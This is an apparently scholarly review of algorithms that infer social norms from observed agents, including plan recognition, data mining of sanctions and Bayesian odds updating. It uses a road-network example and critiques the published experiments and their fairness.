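A real prohibition can lead the algorithm to infer false ones if it keeps compliant agents from reaching other places. In Oren and Meneguzzi's example, norms forbid agents to enter the squares (0,1) and (1,1) of a grid. If the only paths to (0,0) go through those squares, no compliant agent ever visits (0,0), and the algorithm identifies it as prohibited too.

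They reply that this isn't a problem in practice, because an agent that obeys the norms can't reach (0,0) anyway. This is right as long as the other two prohibitions stay in force and the observer obeys them. If the society lifts the ban on (0,1), the path to (0,0) becomes legal, but an observer who still believes in the false prohibition won't use it. Similarly, an agent that has to break a norm in an emergency would count two violations where there is only one, and might choose a worse plan to avoid the imaginary one.

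Methods without a plan library can make a related mistake. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) tested a learner that watches simulated agents gather apples and clean a river. It sometimes inferred that agents must not move when more than 55 percent of the river is dirty, though the society had no such norm. The agents cleaned the river regularly, so it did not get that dirty and the learner could not see anyone move under those conditions. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions" and say that a more sophisticated learner should recognize them.

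A plan library partly protects against this mistake because it lists what the agents could have done instead. It shows that a path to (0,0) exists on the map, but the observer would also have to notice that every such path passes through a square already suspected of being prohibited. None of the three algorithms does this. They evaluate each possible norm separately and don't check whether one prohibition would explain the evidence for another.

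### Routes that are costly but permitted

Suppose there is no norm about C, but the road through it is full of potholes. Travelers would avoid it to protect their tires, and the observer might see the same ten runs as before, with five through B, four through E and one through C. The corrected algorithm would again find a ratio of 9 to 1 and infer that C is prohibited, because the runs don't show why travelers avoided it.

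An observer who knew about the potholes could explain the counts without a norm. Oren and Meneguzzi assume that everyone shares such knowledge, but none of the three algorithms uses it. The algorithms treat all plans for a goal as equally attractive, so any plan that agents dislike looks forbidden by the norms. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that differences in cost create false positives and say they need to extend the method to account for them.

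Lazzarin found this problem when testing a version of Algorithm 1 on a simulated road network. The observer almost always mistook the same roads for prohibited ones, and these were the roads that were inconvenient for the drivers. Longer observation might not solve this, because experienced drivers have no reason to start using an inconvenient road. Lazzarin concludes that a newcomer will probably never discover that such a road is allowed unless it gives up the safety of watching and tries the road itself.

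If the observer only wants to avoid breaking norms, a false ban on a bad road does little harm, since it would rarely want to use that road anyway. The false ban does more harm when the observer's situation differs from that of the others. A newcomer in a truck that can handle potholes would take a longer route for no reason, and if B and E were both closed, it would refuse to travel at all.

Costs also affect whether agents comply. Oren and Meneguzzi point out that a rational agent may break a norm if the benefit of the forbidden plan is greater than the cost of the violation. If C were a much shorter route and the fine for using it were small, many travelers would go through C despite the ban. The counters would then show that C was popular, with no sign of a norm. So an observer who ignores costs can infer nonexistent norms against high-cost plans and miss real norms against low-cost ones.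 Cranefield and colleagues later suggested giving more weight to lower-cost plans, but in their own examples they too treated all plans as equally likely.

### The shared plan library

All of these inferences depend on the assumption that the observer and the agents share one unchanging plan library. That assumption is plausible for a road network, and Cranefield and colleagues add the example of public transport, where anyone can work out the possible plans from the published routes and timetables.

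The assumption is harder to defend when plans depend on skill or local knowledge. An observer that knows a route the others don't, such as a road that opened last week, will see that nobody uses it and may conclude that it is forbidden. If the others know a route that the observer doesn't, the observer can't recognize the plan of anyone who takes it. It also can't learn that the route is forbidden if everyone complies, because the route isn't among the alternatives it compares.

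Cranefield and colleagues suggest that an observer with no other information can fall back on assuming that the other agents are like itself. In a 2015 extended abstract, they describe the shared library as a hypothesis that the observer can adopt to make progress. They also point out that the observer only has to know the plans behind behavior it can see, so it doesn't need to know, for example, how a traveler decides what to eat on the way. Alcaraz and colleagues are more doubtful, and note that in an open-ended environment there may be no plan library to know.

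The algorithms also assume that the runs represent the society, even though they may all come from a single agent. If one commuter who dislikes C makes the journey ten times, the counters end up the same as when ten travelers avoid it. Alcaraz and colleagues say that methods that count behavior generally have this weakness, and tend to confuse personal habits with group norms when the observer watches only a few agents. Counting agents instead of runs could reduce the problem, but the pseudocode has no way to do this.

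### Other limits

Oren and Meneguzzi assume that the plan recognizer returns exactly one plan for each run. When the observations fit several plans, the recognizer has to choose one, and the rest of the algorithm treats that choice as fact. If the observer sees a traveler only at A and D, and the recognizer picks the route through C, the algorithm adds one to the evidence against a ban on C, just as if the observer had seen the traveler there. An observer could instead divide the count among the three routes according to their probability. Oren and Meneguzzi say that the quality of the inferred norms depends heavily on the recognizer's accuracy, and that they hope to use probabilistic recognizers in the future.

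They also assume that agents don't interfere with each other. But a traveler may avoid C because a broken-down truck is blocking the road or because too many others are already there. The algorithm would count this avoidance as evidence of a prohibition even if no norm existed. The problem would be greatest in crowded environments, where a society is also most likely to need norms.

The notation can't express contrary-to-duty obligations, which tell agents what to do once they have failed in another duty. Suppose the society requires anyone who visits C to pay compensation afterwards. A norm's context has to be a task, and having visited C is not one. If the observer saw ten travelers and only the one who visited C paid, it would count nine cases against an obligation to pay and one in favor, and would never connect the payment with the visit. Oren and Meneguzzi note that such norms become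 important as soon as violations are possible, which is the situation Algorithm 2 is for.

The last limit is memory. For the journey from A to D, the observer needs to consider only four places and six moves, each of which could be obligatory or prohibited, so 20 pairs of counters are enough. The number grows quickly when a state includes more than a location. An environment with 40 independent yes-or-no facts has about a trillion possible states, and Algorithm 2 keeps a pair of counters for each of them in every context. Oren and Meneguzzi recognize this problem and suggest compressing the counters, for example by storing only those that differ from their starting value.

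Compression would help because most of those states never occur in any plan. But the observer still has to go through all the alternative plans for each run, and their number can grow much faster than the library. Work from 2026 addresses this problem by replacing the stored plans with planners. In 2016, Cranefield and colleagues, including Oren and Meneguzzi, judged that the version with counters needs too much memory for any domain of reasonable size. By then they had replaced the counters with probabilities and added sanctions as evidence, which all three algorithms ignore.

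## 2015 to 2016: weighing compliance and sanctions together

Data mining needs punished violations and the basic plan recognition algorithm needs full compliance, but most societies are somewhere in between. Cranefield and colleagues, who included inventors of both methods, outlined a way to combine them in 2015 and published the full version in 2016. The observer keeps one number for each candidate norm and raises or lowers it after each run, depending on how well the norm explains the route and any punishment along it.

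### Six types of norm

The environment is a graph, in which points stand for states and links stand for the actions that lead from one state to another. A plan is a path from a starting point to a destination. The travel example already has this form, with five places and six roads. A candidate norm restricts the path in one of six ways:

| Norm | Meaning | Where a path breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| eventually(n) | Visit n at some point | At the end of the path |
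| never(n) | Do not visit n | At each visit to n |
| next(m, n) | From m, go directly to n | At the stop after m |
| not next(m, n) | From m, do not go directly to n | At n |
| eventually(m, n) | After visiting m, visit n later | At the end of the path |
| never(m, n) | After visiting m, do not visit n | At each later visit to n |

The last column matters because the observer checks whether a sanction came at that moment.

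In Oren and Meneguzzi's notation, the context of a norm was a task, but here it is a place the agent has already visited. No norm can mention a destination, so the language can't express the true norm of the travel example, which forbids C only on the way from A to D. The closest candidates are never(C), never(A, C) and not next(A, C). However, the language can express some of the contrary-to-duty obligations that the earlier notation couldn't. If the map had an office P where offenders pay compensation, eventually(C, P) would oblige anyone who had been to C to go to P.

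### Odds against "no norm"

Bayes' theorem is a rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis given new data. It uses the likelihood, the probability of seeing those data if the hypothesis is true. To turn the result into a probability, the observer would normally need a complete list of hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. Norms don't form such a list, because several can hold at once.

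Cranefield and colleagues avoid this problem by working with odds. The odds of a norm are its probability divided by the probability that the society has no norms at all. When new data arrive, the observer updates the odds like this:

new odds = old odds × (likelihood of the data under the norm) / (likelihood of the data under no norm)

The calculation compares only two hypotheses, so the observer can ignore all the others, but the result is harder to interpret. Odds of 37 to 1 don't make a norm 97 percent probable, because several rival norms may have the same odds against "no norm".

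The observer also needs prior odds for each norm. Cranefield and colleagues set them all to 0.5, making each norm half as likely as no norm at the start. Because the prior odds are equal, they don't affect how the norms rank against each other, but they can affect whether a norm ends up more likely than no norm. The figures below leave out the prior odds to show only the strength of the evidence. Including them would halve every figure.

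### The likelihood of a route

To calculate how likely a route is, the observer assumes that an agent first lists all the plans for its goal and then decides whether to comply with the norm. If it complies, it discards the plans that break the norm and picks one of the rest at random. Otherwise it picks at random from the full list. Cranefield and colleagues intend this as a simple model for cases where the observer knows nothing else about the agent, and don't claim that real agents work this way.

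The likelihood of an observed path o under a norm n is then:

p(o | n) = p_comp × W(permitted plans containing o) / W(permitted plans) + (1 − p_comp) × W(all plans containing o) / W(all plans)

Here p_comp is the compliance rate, the probability that the agent lets the norm restrict its choice. Permitted plans are the plans for the agent's goal that don't break n. W is the total weight of a set of plans, which equals the number of plans in the set if all plans are equally attractive. Under "no norm" every plan is permitted, so the likelihood is the last fraction.

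The candidate norm never(C), with a compliance rate of 0.99, permits two of the three routes. Under this norm, the likelihood of a run through B is 0.99 × 1/2 + 0.01 × 1/3, or about 0.498. Without a norm it would be 1/3, so the run multiplies the odds of the norm by 1.495. A run through E does the same. For a run through C, the first term is zero and the likelihood is 0.01 × 1/3, which multiplies the odds by 0.01.

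The name "compliance rate" is slightly misleading, because an agent that ignores the norms may still obey them by accident. Cranefield and Dhiman (2021), in *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, prefer to call such an agent's behavior "non-normative". In the travel example, a traveler who ignores the ban still avoids C two times out of three, so one run in 300 goes through C at a compliance rate of 0.99, and one run in ten at a rate of 0.7.

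The formula also corrects an error in both earlier plan recognition algorithms, which inferred a false obligation to reach D. Every route from A to D satisfies eventually(D), so every plan on the list is permitted. The two likelihoods are therefore equal, and the odds stay at their starting value.

If the observer knows no plan for the agent's goal, it skips this part of the update. If every plan for the goal breaks the norm, it sets the first term to zero, because it assumes a compliant agent would have abandoned the goal. The odds of never(D) therefore fall with each traveler who arrives at D. This is reasonable if the observer would also notice the travelers who stayed at home. If it sees only those who set out, nobody will appear to obey a ban on D, even if 99 percent of travelers do.

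### The likelihood of a punishment

The second likelihood covers the sanctioning signals. It depends on three probabilities, which Cranefield and colleagues assume are the same throughout the society:

- p_obs is the probability that someone who could punish a violation notices it.
- p_sanc is the probability that they punish a violation they have noticed.
- p_pun is the probability of a stray punishment at any given stop, for example out of malice or because the traveler offended someone's personal values.

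The observer can't tell a stray punishment from a real sanction. For each stop on the path, it looks up the probability of what it saw:

| | Signal | No signal |
|---|---|---|
| The stop breaks the norm | p_pun + (1 − p_pun) × p_obs × p_sanc | (1 − p_pun) × (1 − p_obs × p_sanc) |
| The stop does not break the norm | p_pun | 1 − p_pun |

The entry for a violation with a signal covers the case where the punishment was stray and the case where there was no stray punishment but someone noticed the violation and punished it. The likelihood for the whole path is the product of the entries for its stops. Under "no norm", nothing is a violation, so only the bottom row applies. Stops that don't break the norm have the same probability under both hypotheses, so they cancel out.

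In their experiments, Cranefield and colleagues set p_obs and p_sanc to 0.99 and p_pun to 0.01. A violation then draws a signal with probability 0.9803, compared with 0.01 for a stop that breaks no norm, so a signal at C multiplies the odds of never(C) by about 98. The probabilities of no signal are 0.0197 and 0.99 respectively, so a stop at C that draws no signal multiplies the odds by about 0.02.

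The observer multiplies this factor by the one for the route. This doesn't count the same evidence twice, because the route factor depends on which route the traveler took, while this one depends on what happened to the traveler along the way.

### The ten runs

Each run now changes the odds of never(C) by one of three factors:

| Run | Compliance rate 0.99 | Compliance rate 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids C | 1.495 | 1.35 |
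| Visits C and is punished | 0.98 | 29 |
| Visits C and is not punished | 0.0002 | 0.006 |

Nine of the ten travelers avoid C. At a compliance rate of 0.99, each of these nine runs multiplies the odds by 1.495, for a combined factor of about 37. At a rate of 0.7, the combined factor is about 15. The observer then multiplies by the factor for the tenth traveler, who goes through C. The order of the runs doesn't affect the result.

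The table below gives the totals. It also shows what happens if a violation is punished only a quarter of the time, for instance because others notice half of all violations and punish half of those.

| Chance that a violation is noticed and punished | Tenth traveler | Compliance rate 0.99 | Compliance rate 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Punished | 37 | 438 |
| 0.98 | Not punished | 0.007 | 0.09 |
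| 0.25 | Punished | 9.6 | 115 |
| 0.25 | Not punished | 0.28 | 3.4 |

If someone rebukes the traveler at C, the evidence favors the norm in every case. If nobody does, the observer rejects the norm in three of the four cases and keeps it only when compliance and punishment are both fairly unreliable. In that case, with a prior of 0.5, the final odds in favor of the norm are about 1.7.

The same calculation eliminates next(A, B), the false obligation to go from A to B that the data mining method produced. Each traveler who goes through B makes next(A, B) more likely, but four travelers went through E and nobody punished them. With the paper's sanctioning values and a compliance rate of 0.7, the odds of next(A, B) fall below 1 in 100,000, whether or not anyone rebuked the traveler at C.

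### Why the assumed rates decide the verdict

At a compliance rate of 0.99, a punished visit to C barely changes the odds of a norm, because it is unlikely whether or not the norm exists. If there is a norm, the traveler must be one of the 1 percent who ignore it. If there is no norm, the punishment must be a stray one, which also has a probability of 1 percent. At a compliance rate of 0.7, 30 percent of travelers ignore the norm, so a punished visit is unlikely only if there is no norm, and it multiplies the odds of a norm by 29.

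An unpunished visit to C is evidence against the norm because it suggests that the traveler felt free to go there and that nobody who saw it objected. At a compliance rate of 0.99, it takes 22 runs that avoid C to offset one such visit, and at 0.7 it takes 18. If violations are punished only a quarter of the time, the lack of punishment is weaker evidence against the norm, and five runs are enough at a compliance rate of 0.7.

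Lowering the sanctioning rate doesn't always keep the observer from rejecting the norm. At a compliance rate of 0.99, the ten routes alone give the norm odds of 0.37, so the observer would reject it even if it knew that nobody ever punished anything. At a compliance rate of 0.7, the routes give odds of 4.5, and the observer still accepts the norm after an unpunished visit as long as the chance of punishment is below about 78 percent.

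The direction of these changes matches how people reason. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, asked people how likely it was that a norm against littering existed. Participants thought the norm less likely after someone dropped a piece of paper, and more likely again if a bystander then told the person to pick it up. But this supports only the direction of the changes, not their size, which depends on the assumed rates.

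The observer doesn't have to assume one set of rates. The likelihood under "no norm" doesn't depend on the compliance rate or on the chance that a violation is punished, so the figures in the table of totals are directly comparable. With a punished visit, for example, the figure is 438 for a ban with 70 percent compliance and 37 for a ban with 99 percent compliance, so the data fit the first about 12 times better. The fit is better because a compliance rate of 0.7 predicts exactly the one visit in ten that the observer saw.

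An observer that considered all four combinations of rates equally plausible could average the totals, which would give odds of about 150 if the traveler was punished and about 0.93 if not. The second figure is close to even, which seems right for an observer that has seen one unpunished visit in ten runs and doesn't know how strict the society is. Cranefield and colleagues instead fix the rates in advance, so the observer's confidence is justified only if those rates are roughly right.

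### What travelers would do without a norm

The 2013 counters gave C a ratio of 9 to 1 in favor of a prohibition, regardless of how many other routes there were. The Bayesian method takes the number of routes into account. Let q be the probability that a traveler would take a forbidden route if there were no norm. Each run that avoids those routes then multiplies the odds of a norm by 1 + p_comp × q / (1 − q). If all routes are equally likely and only C is forbidden, q is 1/3 with three routes and 1/10 with ten, so avoiding C is much less informative when there are ten.

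At a compliance rate of 0.7, and ignoring sanctions, nine runs that avoid C and one that visits it give odds of 4.5 in favor of a norm when there are three routes. With ten routes, the same runs give odds of 0.59, which is slight evidence against a norm.

The observer can use the weights in the formula to account for the potholed road in a similar way. If it knows that the potholes would keep nine out of ten travelers away from C anyway, it can give that route a lower weight, so that q is again 1/10. The odds are then 0.59 again, so the observer no longer mistakes the bad road for a forbidden one. This only works if the observer knows how much travelers dislike potholes.

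Equal weights do not solve the problem of duplicate plans. If there is a second road from C to D, two of the four plans go through C, so the observer expects half of all travelers to visit C when there is no norm. The same ten runs then give odds of 36 instead of 4.5. The observer could correct this by splitting one route's weight between the two roads, but it would have to recognize that travelers see them as variants of a single route.

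### Norms that the evidence cannot separate

The observer now has good evidence for never(C) in some of these cases, but it has exactly the same evidence for not next(A, C), which forbids only the direct road from A to C. On this map, a traveler from A to D breaks both norms at the same stop by going through C, and breaks neither by taking any other route. The two norms therefore have the same likelihood for every run from A to D, and their odds stay equal however many runs the observer sees. The same is true of never(A, C).

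Other journeys could distinguish the two norms. If there were a road from B to C, a traveler who went from A to B and then C would break never(C) but not the ban on the direct road. A traveler who went from E through C would also break only never(C). Until the observer sees such journeys, it has to guess how far the ban extends. It may avoid C on trips where C is permitted if it adopts never(C), or visit C by another road and be punished if it adopts not next(A, C).

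A ban on going from C to D also rules out the route through C, since there is no other way to continue to D. So does an obligation to visit B after C, because no road on this map leads from C to B. If nobody is punished, these norms have the same odds as never(C). The six types yield at least eight such candidates on this small map, so an observer that simply adopted the highest-ranking norms could adopt eight that all rule out the same route.

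A punishment helps distinguish some of these norms. A traveler breaks never(C) on arriving at C, but breaks the ban on going from C to D only on arriving at D. A rebuke at C therefore fits never(C) but comes too early for the other ban. With the paper's sanctioning values, one such rebuke makes never(C) nearly 5,000 times more likely than the other ban. It doesn't help distinguish never(C) from not next(A, C).

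Cranefield and colleagues use a similar example to explain why norms aren't independent hypotheses. If only two routes lead to a destination, prohibiting one has the same effect as requiring the other. This would happen in the travel example if the road through E closed. In their experiments, they therefore judge the observer by whether it behaves correctly, not by whether it names the right norm. This makes sense for a newcomer who will make the same journeys as everyone else, but it is less reassuring for one who will travel elsewhere, where the two norms may require different behavior.

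An observer could also favor simpler norms by giving them higher prior odds. Cranefield and Dhiman do this in their later work on norm languages with too many norms to list.

### One norm at a time

The observer compares each candidate norm with a society that has no norms, and never considers two norms together. This can mislead it when one norm explains the evidence for another. In Oren and Meneguzzi's grid example, the observer would still raise the odds of a ban on the square that the two real bans cut off.

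Cranefield and colleagues say that their approach could be extended to sets of norms, but argue that it is still useful to find the best individual norms first and then consider combinations of them. The number of combinations is an obstacle, since one graph in their 2015 experiments had almost 2,000 possible norms, which would form nearly two million pairs.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan faced the same obstacle and also updated each norm as if it were the only one. Their learner often inferred overlapping rules, such as one that applied when more than 30 percent of the river was dirty and another that applied above 40 percent. They attribute the overlap to updating each norm separately, which prevents one norm from "explaining away" the evidence for another.

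### Goals, gaps and late punishments

The observer must know where each traveler started and where it is going. Cranefield and colleagues argue that an observer that has recognized a traveler's plan also knows the traveler's goal, and can often work out the starting point. But a mistake creates false evidence. Suppose the observer sees a traveler go from A to E and assumes the traveler is heading for D. The observer counts this as a decision to avoid C and multiplies the odds of never(C) by 1.495. If the traveler was only going to E, the route through C was never an option, so the odds should not have changed.

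The observed part of a path must also have no gaps. If the observer misses the middle of the tenth run, the most sensible factor for that run is 1, which makes the total for never(C) 37 at a compliance rate of 0.99. If the observer had seen the traveler at C and nobody had objected, the total would have been 0.007. An unseen violation therefore leaves the odds about 5,000 times higher than one that is seen but not sanctioned. Using a factor of 1 is fair if gaps occur at random, but it biases the result if travelers are harder to see when they break a norm.

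The observer links a sanction to a violation only if the sanction follows immediately. If someone rebukes the traveler at D for having visited C, the observer treats the visit to C as unpunished and the rebuke as a stray punishment. At a compliance rate of 0.7, the visit then multiplies the odds by 0.006 instead of 29. Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge that handling delayed sanctions would need a more complex likelihood that matches each sanction with the earlier violations that might have caused it. Some recent work keeps the simpler assumption. In *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test environment for language models, every sanction is public and immediate.

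The model also handles stray punishments poorly, because it treats them as independent accidents. Suppose a bully stands at E and shouts at all four travelers who pass. With the paper's sanctioning values and a compliance rate of 0.7, the observer concludes that E is forbidden, with odds of more than four million to one. Yet one persistent bully is much more likely than four independent accidents in the same place. Cranefield and colleagues suggest that an observer could keep track of whom it trusts, and give less weight to someone who often punishes agents that are usually well behaved.

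### Estimating the rates from data

The observer also needs to know the compliance and sanctioning rates before it knows the norms, and a newcomer would probably not know them. Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield (2020), in *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database*, adapted the method to news records of how governments treat each other and estimated the rates from those records. They counted how often countries complied with each candidate norm and how often a violation drew disapproval. They added one to the count and two to the total so that no estimated rate would be exactly zero or one.

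For the ten runs, this gives never(C) a compliance rate of 10/12, or 0.83. If nobody rebuked the traveler at C, the estimated chance of punishment is 1/3. Putting these rates into the two 2016 likelihoods gives odds of about 2.6, so the observer keeps the norm. However, the observer has used the same runs to choose the rates and to test the norm, which biases the test toward the norm. If violations go unpunished, the estimated chance of punishment falls, which makes the lack of punishment weaker evidence against the norm.

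Murali and colleagues also dropped two of the earlier requirements. A sanction can come later in the sequence of events, and the observer uses a statistical model of which events tend to follow which instead of a plan library. They still weighed one norm at a time. Of 1,640 candidate norms, 173 explained about half a million sequences of events better than "no norm" did.

The highest-ranking norm was an obligation for governments to consult each other. Countries complied with it in only 22.5 percent of the sequences, and about 1 percent of the violations drew a sanction. It is hard to see why this is a norm and not just something governments often do. Murali and colleagues recognize the distinction. They take sanctions as a reason to believe that their norms are real, but say that social scientists would need to check them. The sanctions are weak support here, because governments express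 disapproval for many reasons and may not have been responding to the failure to consult. A plan library would have given the observer some idea of what else the governments could have done.

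## 2013 to 2016: tests of plan recognition against data mining

Few researchers have tested these methods. Oren and Meneguzzi mention an unpublished trial on a simulated road network, in which an earlier version of their algorithm identified the norms when every driver complied. They give no figures and leave a detailed evaluation to future work. Figures are available for two other tests, one in a master's thesis that Lazzarin completed in October 2013 and the other in the experiments that Cranefield and colleagues published in 2016 with their Bayesian method. Both tests use simulations to compare plan recognition with data mining.

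### A road network with gaps in the view

Lazzarin simulated a network of 16 places. It had 30 one-way roads that were always open, and the program added five forbidden roads at random at the start of each repetition. Three agents drove around the network. Each picked a destination, drove there by a route that wasn't always the shortest, and rested until the others had arrived. They never used a forbidden road. The observer knew all 35 roads, but not which five were forbidden.

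The observer used a version of Algorithm 1, which assumes that agents never break a norm. It reconstructed each agent's route and planned a shortest route between the same two places. It then suspected any road on the planned route that it had not yet recorded an agent using. Oren and Meneguzzi's original compares the observed plan with every alternative, so Lazzarin's version marks fewer roads as suspect.

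There were 40 repetitions for each condition, and each ended once the agents had made about 400 moves in total. The conditions differed in how often the observer saw where the agents were:

| The observer sees | Forbidden roads identified, out of 5 | Forbidden roads wrongly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Every move | Almost 5 | 0 |
| Every second move | 3.7 | About 1 |
| Every third move | 1.4 | About 3.5 |
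| Every fourth move | Usually 0 or 1 | Almost 5 |

In every condition, the observer rarely suspected that a permitted road was prohibited. When it saw every move, it usually made no such mistakes in a repetition, and never more than two.

As Lazzarin points out, the first row doesn't test plan recognition, because an observer that sees every move has nothing to reconstruct. The other rows do test it, and the results get worse quickly. In one example from the thesis, an agent drives from place 9 to place 11 through place 10. The observer sees it only at 9 and 11, and knows that it could also have gone through place 13. But the road from 9 to 13 is forbidden. The observer picks one of the two routes at random, and if it picks the wrong one, it permanently records the forbidden road as permitted.

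The size of the network helps explain why the decline is so steep. With 35 roads and 16 places, each place has about two roads leading out of it. From each place, an agent can make about five journeys of two moves, ten of three moves and 23 of four moves. By the fourth move, the possible journeys outnumber the places where they can end, so most sightings fit several routes.

Watching for longer makes this problem worse. In the travel example, an observer that sees only every second move sees each traveler at A and then at D. If it guesses the route at random, it has a one in three chance of guessing C each time. Even if nobody ever visits C, the chance that it has cleared C is 80 percent after four runs and 98 percent after ten.

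Lazzarin suggests ranking the possible routes by probability instead of choosing one at random. A stricter rule would clear a road only if every route that fits the sightings uses it. As long as all agents comply, this rule can never clear a forbidden road, because the agent's real route is always among those that fit, but the observer would take longer to clear the permitted roads. The thesis doesn't test either remedy.

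### The rival that watched for violations

Lazzarin also adapted the data mining method for prohibitions to the same network. The method relies on violations, so the agents now ignored the norms in half of their plans. Whenever an agent used a forbidden road, the observer learned that someone had recently broken a norm, but not who. It treated the last two moves of all three agents as suspect, then discarded any road that made up at least 1/35 of all moves.

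The program made almost 11 mistakes per repetition on average, all of them permitted roads that it took to be forbidden. It wrongly suspected about a third of the permitted roads. Lazzarin couldn't find a threshold that worked well and tried letting the program adjust it. The program lowered the threshold if its list of suspected roads reached seven and raised it if the list fell below two. These limits gave the program a hint about how many forbidden roads there were. It then wrongly suspected fewer permitted roads, but it cleared more forbidden roads than it identified.

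The design made the task hard for this observer because each violation left up to six moves as possible offenses, and often only one of them was the offense. The original method uses only the punished agent's actions. It also has an identification threshold, which Lazzarin's version leaves out.

Lazzarin concludes that plan recognition is the better choice, even when the observer can't see everything. The test gives only limited support for this, because one observer watched agents that never broke a norm and the other watched agents that often did. Each population suited the method's assumptions, so the results show how each method performs under favorable conditions, not which would do better in the same society. The limit of 400 moves also favored plan recognition. Lazzarin chose it because the plan recognition observer nearly always finished within that limit in early trials.

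The two observers also made different kinds of mistakes. The violation-based observer, with its fixed threshold, was too cautious and would have taken unnecessary detours. The plan-based observer, when it saw only every third or fourth move, believed most of the forbidden roads were open and would have driven down them. A newcomer that mainly wants to avoid punishment might prefer the violation-based observer, even though it made about three times as many mistakes as the plan-based observer did when seeing every third move.

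### Measuring behavior instead of norms

Cranefield and colleagues tested all three methods on the same society. They used a random graph with 35 places and chose seven norms for the observer to discover. A simulated traveler produced the runs. It knew the norms but ignored them with a fixed probability.

Since different norms can rule out the same routes, the researchers scored what the observer would do if it followed the norms it had inferred. Behavioral precision is the share of the observer's plans that obey the true norms, so an observer with low precision often breaks norms. Behavioral recall is the share of all plans permitted by the true norms that the observer allows itself, so an observer with low recall avoids things it is free to do.

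In the travel example, where the true norm rules out the route through C, the measures work like this:

| Norms the observer adopts | Routes it allows | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on C | B and E | 100% | 100% |
| Bans on B and C | E | 100% | 50% |
| None | B, C and E | 67% | 100% |
| Bans on B, C and E | None | 0% | 0% |

The last row has no plans to score, so precision is strictly undefined. Cranefield and colleagues appear to record such cases as zero.

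They first tested the Bayesian method alone, with 100 observations. When the traveler ignored the norms 1 percent of the time, precision started at about 55 percent without sanctions and 60 percent with them. Precision and recall both rose quickly over the first ten observations and slowly after that. When the traveler ignored the norms 30 percent of the time, seeing sanctions improved precision but reduced recall, possibly because stray punishments made the observer avoid permitted routes. The paper concludes that sanctions substantially improved recall, which contradicts these results.

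It is unclear whether the number of norms affects the results. In their 2015 abstract, Cranefield and colleagues reported that, when violation rates were low, the observer complied at least 70 percent of the time if there were many norms and up to 99 percent if there were few. In 2016 both measures rose slightly as they added norms, but the results varied too much for them to conclude that the number had any effect.

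### The three methods compared

For the comparison, each observer saw 20 runs, including any sanctions. The traveler ignored the norms in 1, 30, 60 or 100 percent of the runs. The table gives average precision and recall after the twentieth run:

| Runs that ignore the norms | Bayesian method | Data mining | Plan recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% / 96% | 45% / 5% | 0% / 0% |
| 30% | 67% / 85% | 5% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
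| 60% | 62% / 81% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 100% | 57% / 74% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

"Plan recognition" here means Oren and Meneguzzi's version with counters, Algorithm 2. After 20 runs, the Bayesian method did better in every comparison. After a single run, with 60 percent of runs ignoring the norms, plan recognition had higher precision, at 80 percent against 58, but the Bayesian method had much higher recall, at 35 percent against 15.

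Cranefield and colleagues say that they repeated each test 50 times, but their averages suggest 20 repetitions. An observer infers a whole number of norms each time, so an average over 50 repetitions must be a multiple of 0.02, and the data mining observer's average of 10.55 norms is not. All of the average norm counts are multiples of 0.05, as they would be with 20 repetitions. The methods differ by far too much for this to change their ranking, but having fewer repetitions makes the smaller differences less reliable.

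A more serious problem is that the comparison has no baseline. An observer that adopted no norms would have a recall of 100 percent, and its precision would be the share of all plans that comply. In the travel example, that gives 67 percent precision and 100 percent recall, close to the Bayesian method's 65 and 96 percent in the first row. Cranefield and colleagues don't report what share of the plans on their graph complied. If it was around 60 percent, the Bayesian observer had learned very little about what to avoid. The results show that the Bayesian method is much better than observers that forbid nearly everything, but not that it is better than ignoring the norms.

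### Why the other two methods allowed almost nothing

The standard deviations suggest that the rival observers did not break norms constantly, although their precision scores make it look that way. In the first row, for instance, data mining has an average precision of 45 percent with a standard deviation of almost 50. That is the largest standard deviation possible for this average, and it occurs only if every repetition scored either 0 or 100. The same is true of all the other nonzero precision scores for both rivals.

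These observers rarely broke norms, but they could do very little. Whenever one allowed itself any compliant plan, all the plans it allowed were compliant. In the other repetitions it allowed no compliant plan, and probably no plan at all. With data mining in the first row, the observer could act in nine of the 20 repetitions, and in those it allowed about 12 percent of the permitted plans.

Cranefield and colleagues attribute this to the rivals inferring many more norms than the Bayesian method, but that is true only of plan recognition. Plan recognition inferred between 25 and 30 norms, the Bayesian observer adopted 18, and the data mining observer never averaged more than about 17. Which norms an observer adopts matters more than how many, because two obligations that no single route can meet are enough to rule out every plan.

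Conflicting obligations may also explain why plan recognition still allowed some plans after one run but none in any repetition after five. Algorithm 2 treats whatever a traveler does as possible evidence of an obligation on that journey. The 2016 norm language can't mention a destination, so the same obligation would apply to every journey. After five different journeys, the observer could believe that it must visit places that no single route connects. The algorithm also forbids any place that nobody has visited, even without evidence for a ban, which rules out most of the remaining routes.

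The data mining results are harder to explain. The norms were ignored in 1 percent of runs, and a stray punishment occurred at 1 percent of stops, so even a run of ten stops would contain a sanction only about one time in ten. Yet the observer inferred about eight norms on average from a single run, and the original method can't infer norms without a sanction. Cranefield and colleagues must have adapted the method, but they don't explain how.

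They also don't mention that the observer asks another agent about its candidate norms. An observer that adopts them all without asking will be too strict.

### How fair the comparison was

The inventors of both rival methods co-wrote the paper, so they had no obvious reason to make those methods look bad. But several features of the test favored the Bayesian method.

Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote the true norms in the Bayesian method's own language. They argue that the comparison is still valid because they measured behavior, not the wording of the norms. This answers the objection that a rival method might express the right rule differently, but it doesn't address rules that change meaning in translation, such as an obligation that loses its destination.

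The Bayesian observer also had accurate information about the society. The simulated traveler chose its routes exactly as the likelihood formula assumes, and the observer knew how often others noticed violations, punished them, or punished someone for no reason. In the travel example, different assumed rates could reverse the verdict, but the test doesn't show how the method performs with the wrong rates. It also doesn't show how the method performs when violations go unpunished, because about 98 percent of them were punished.

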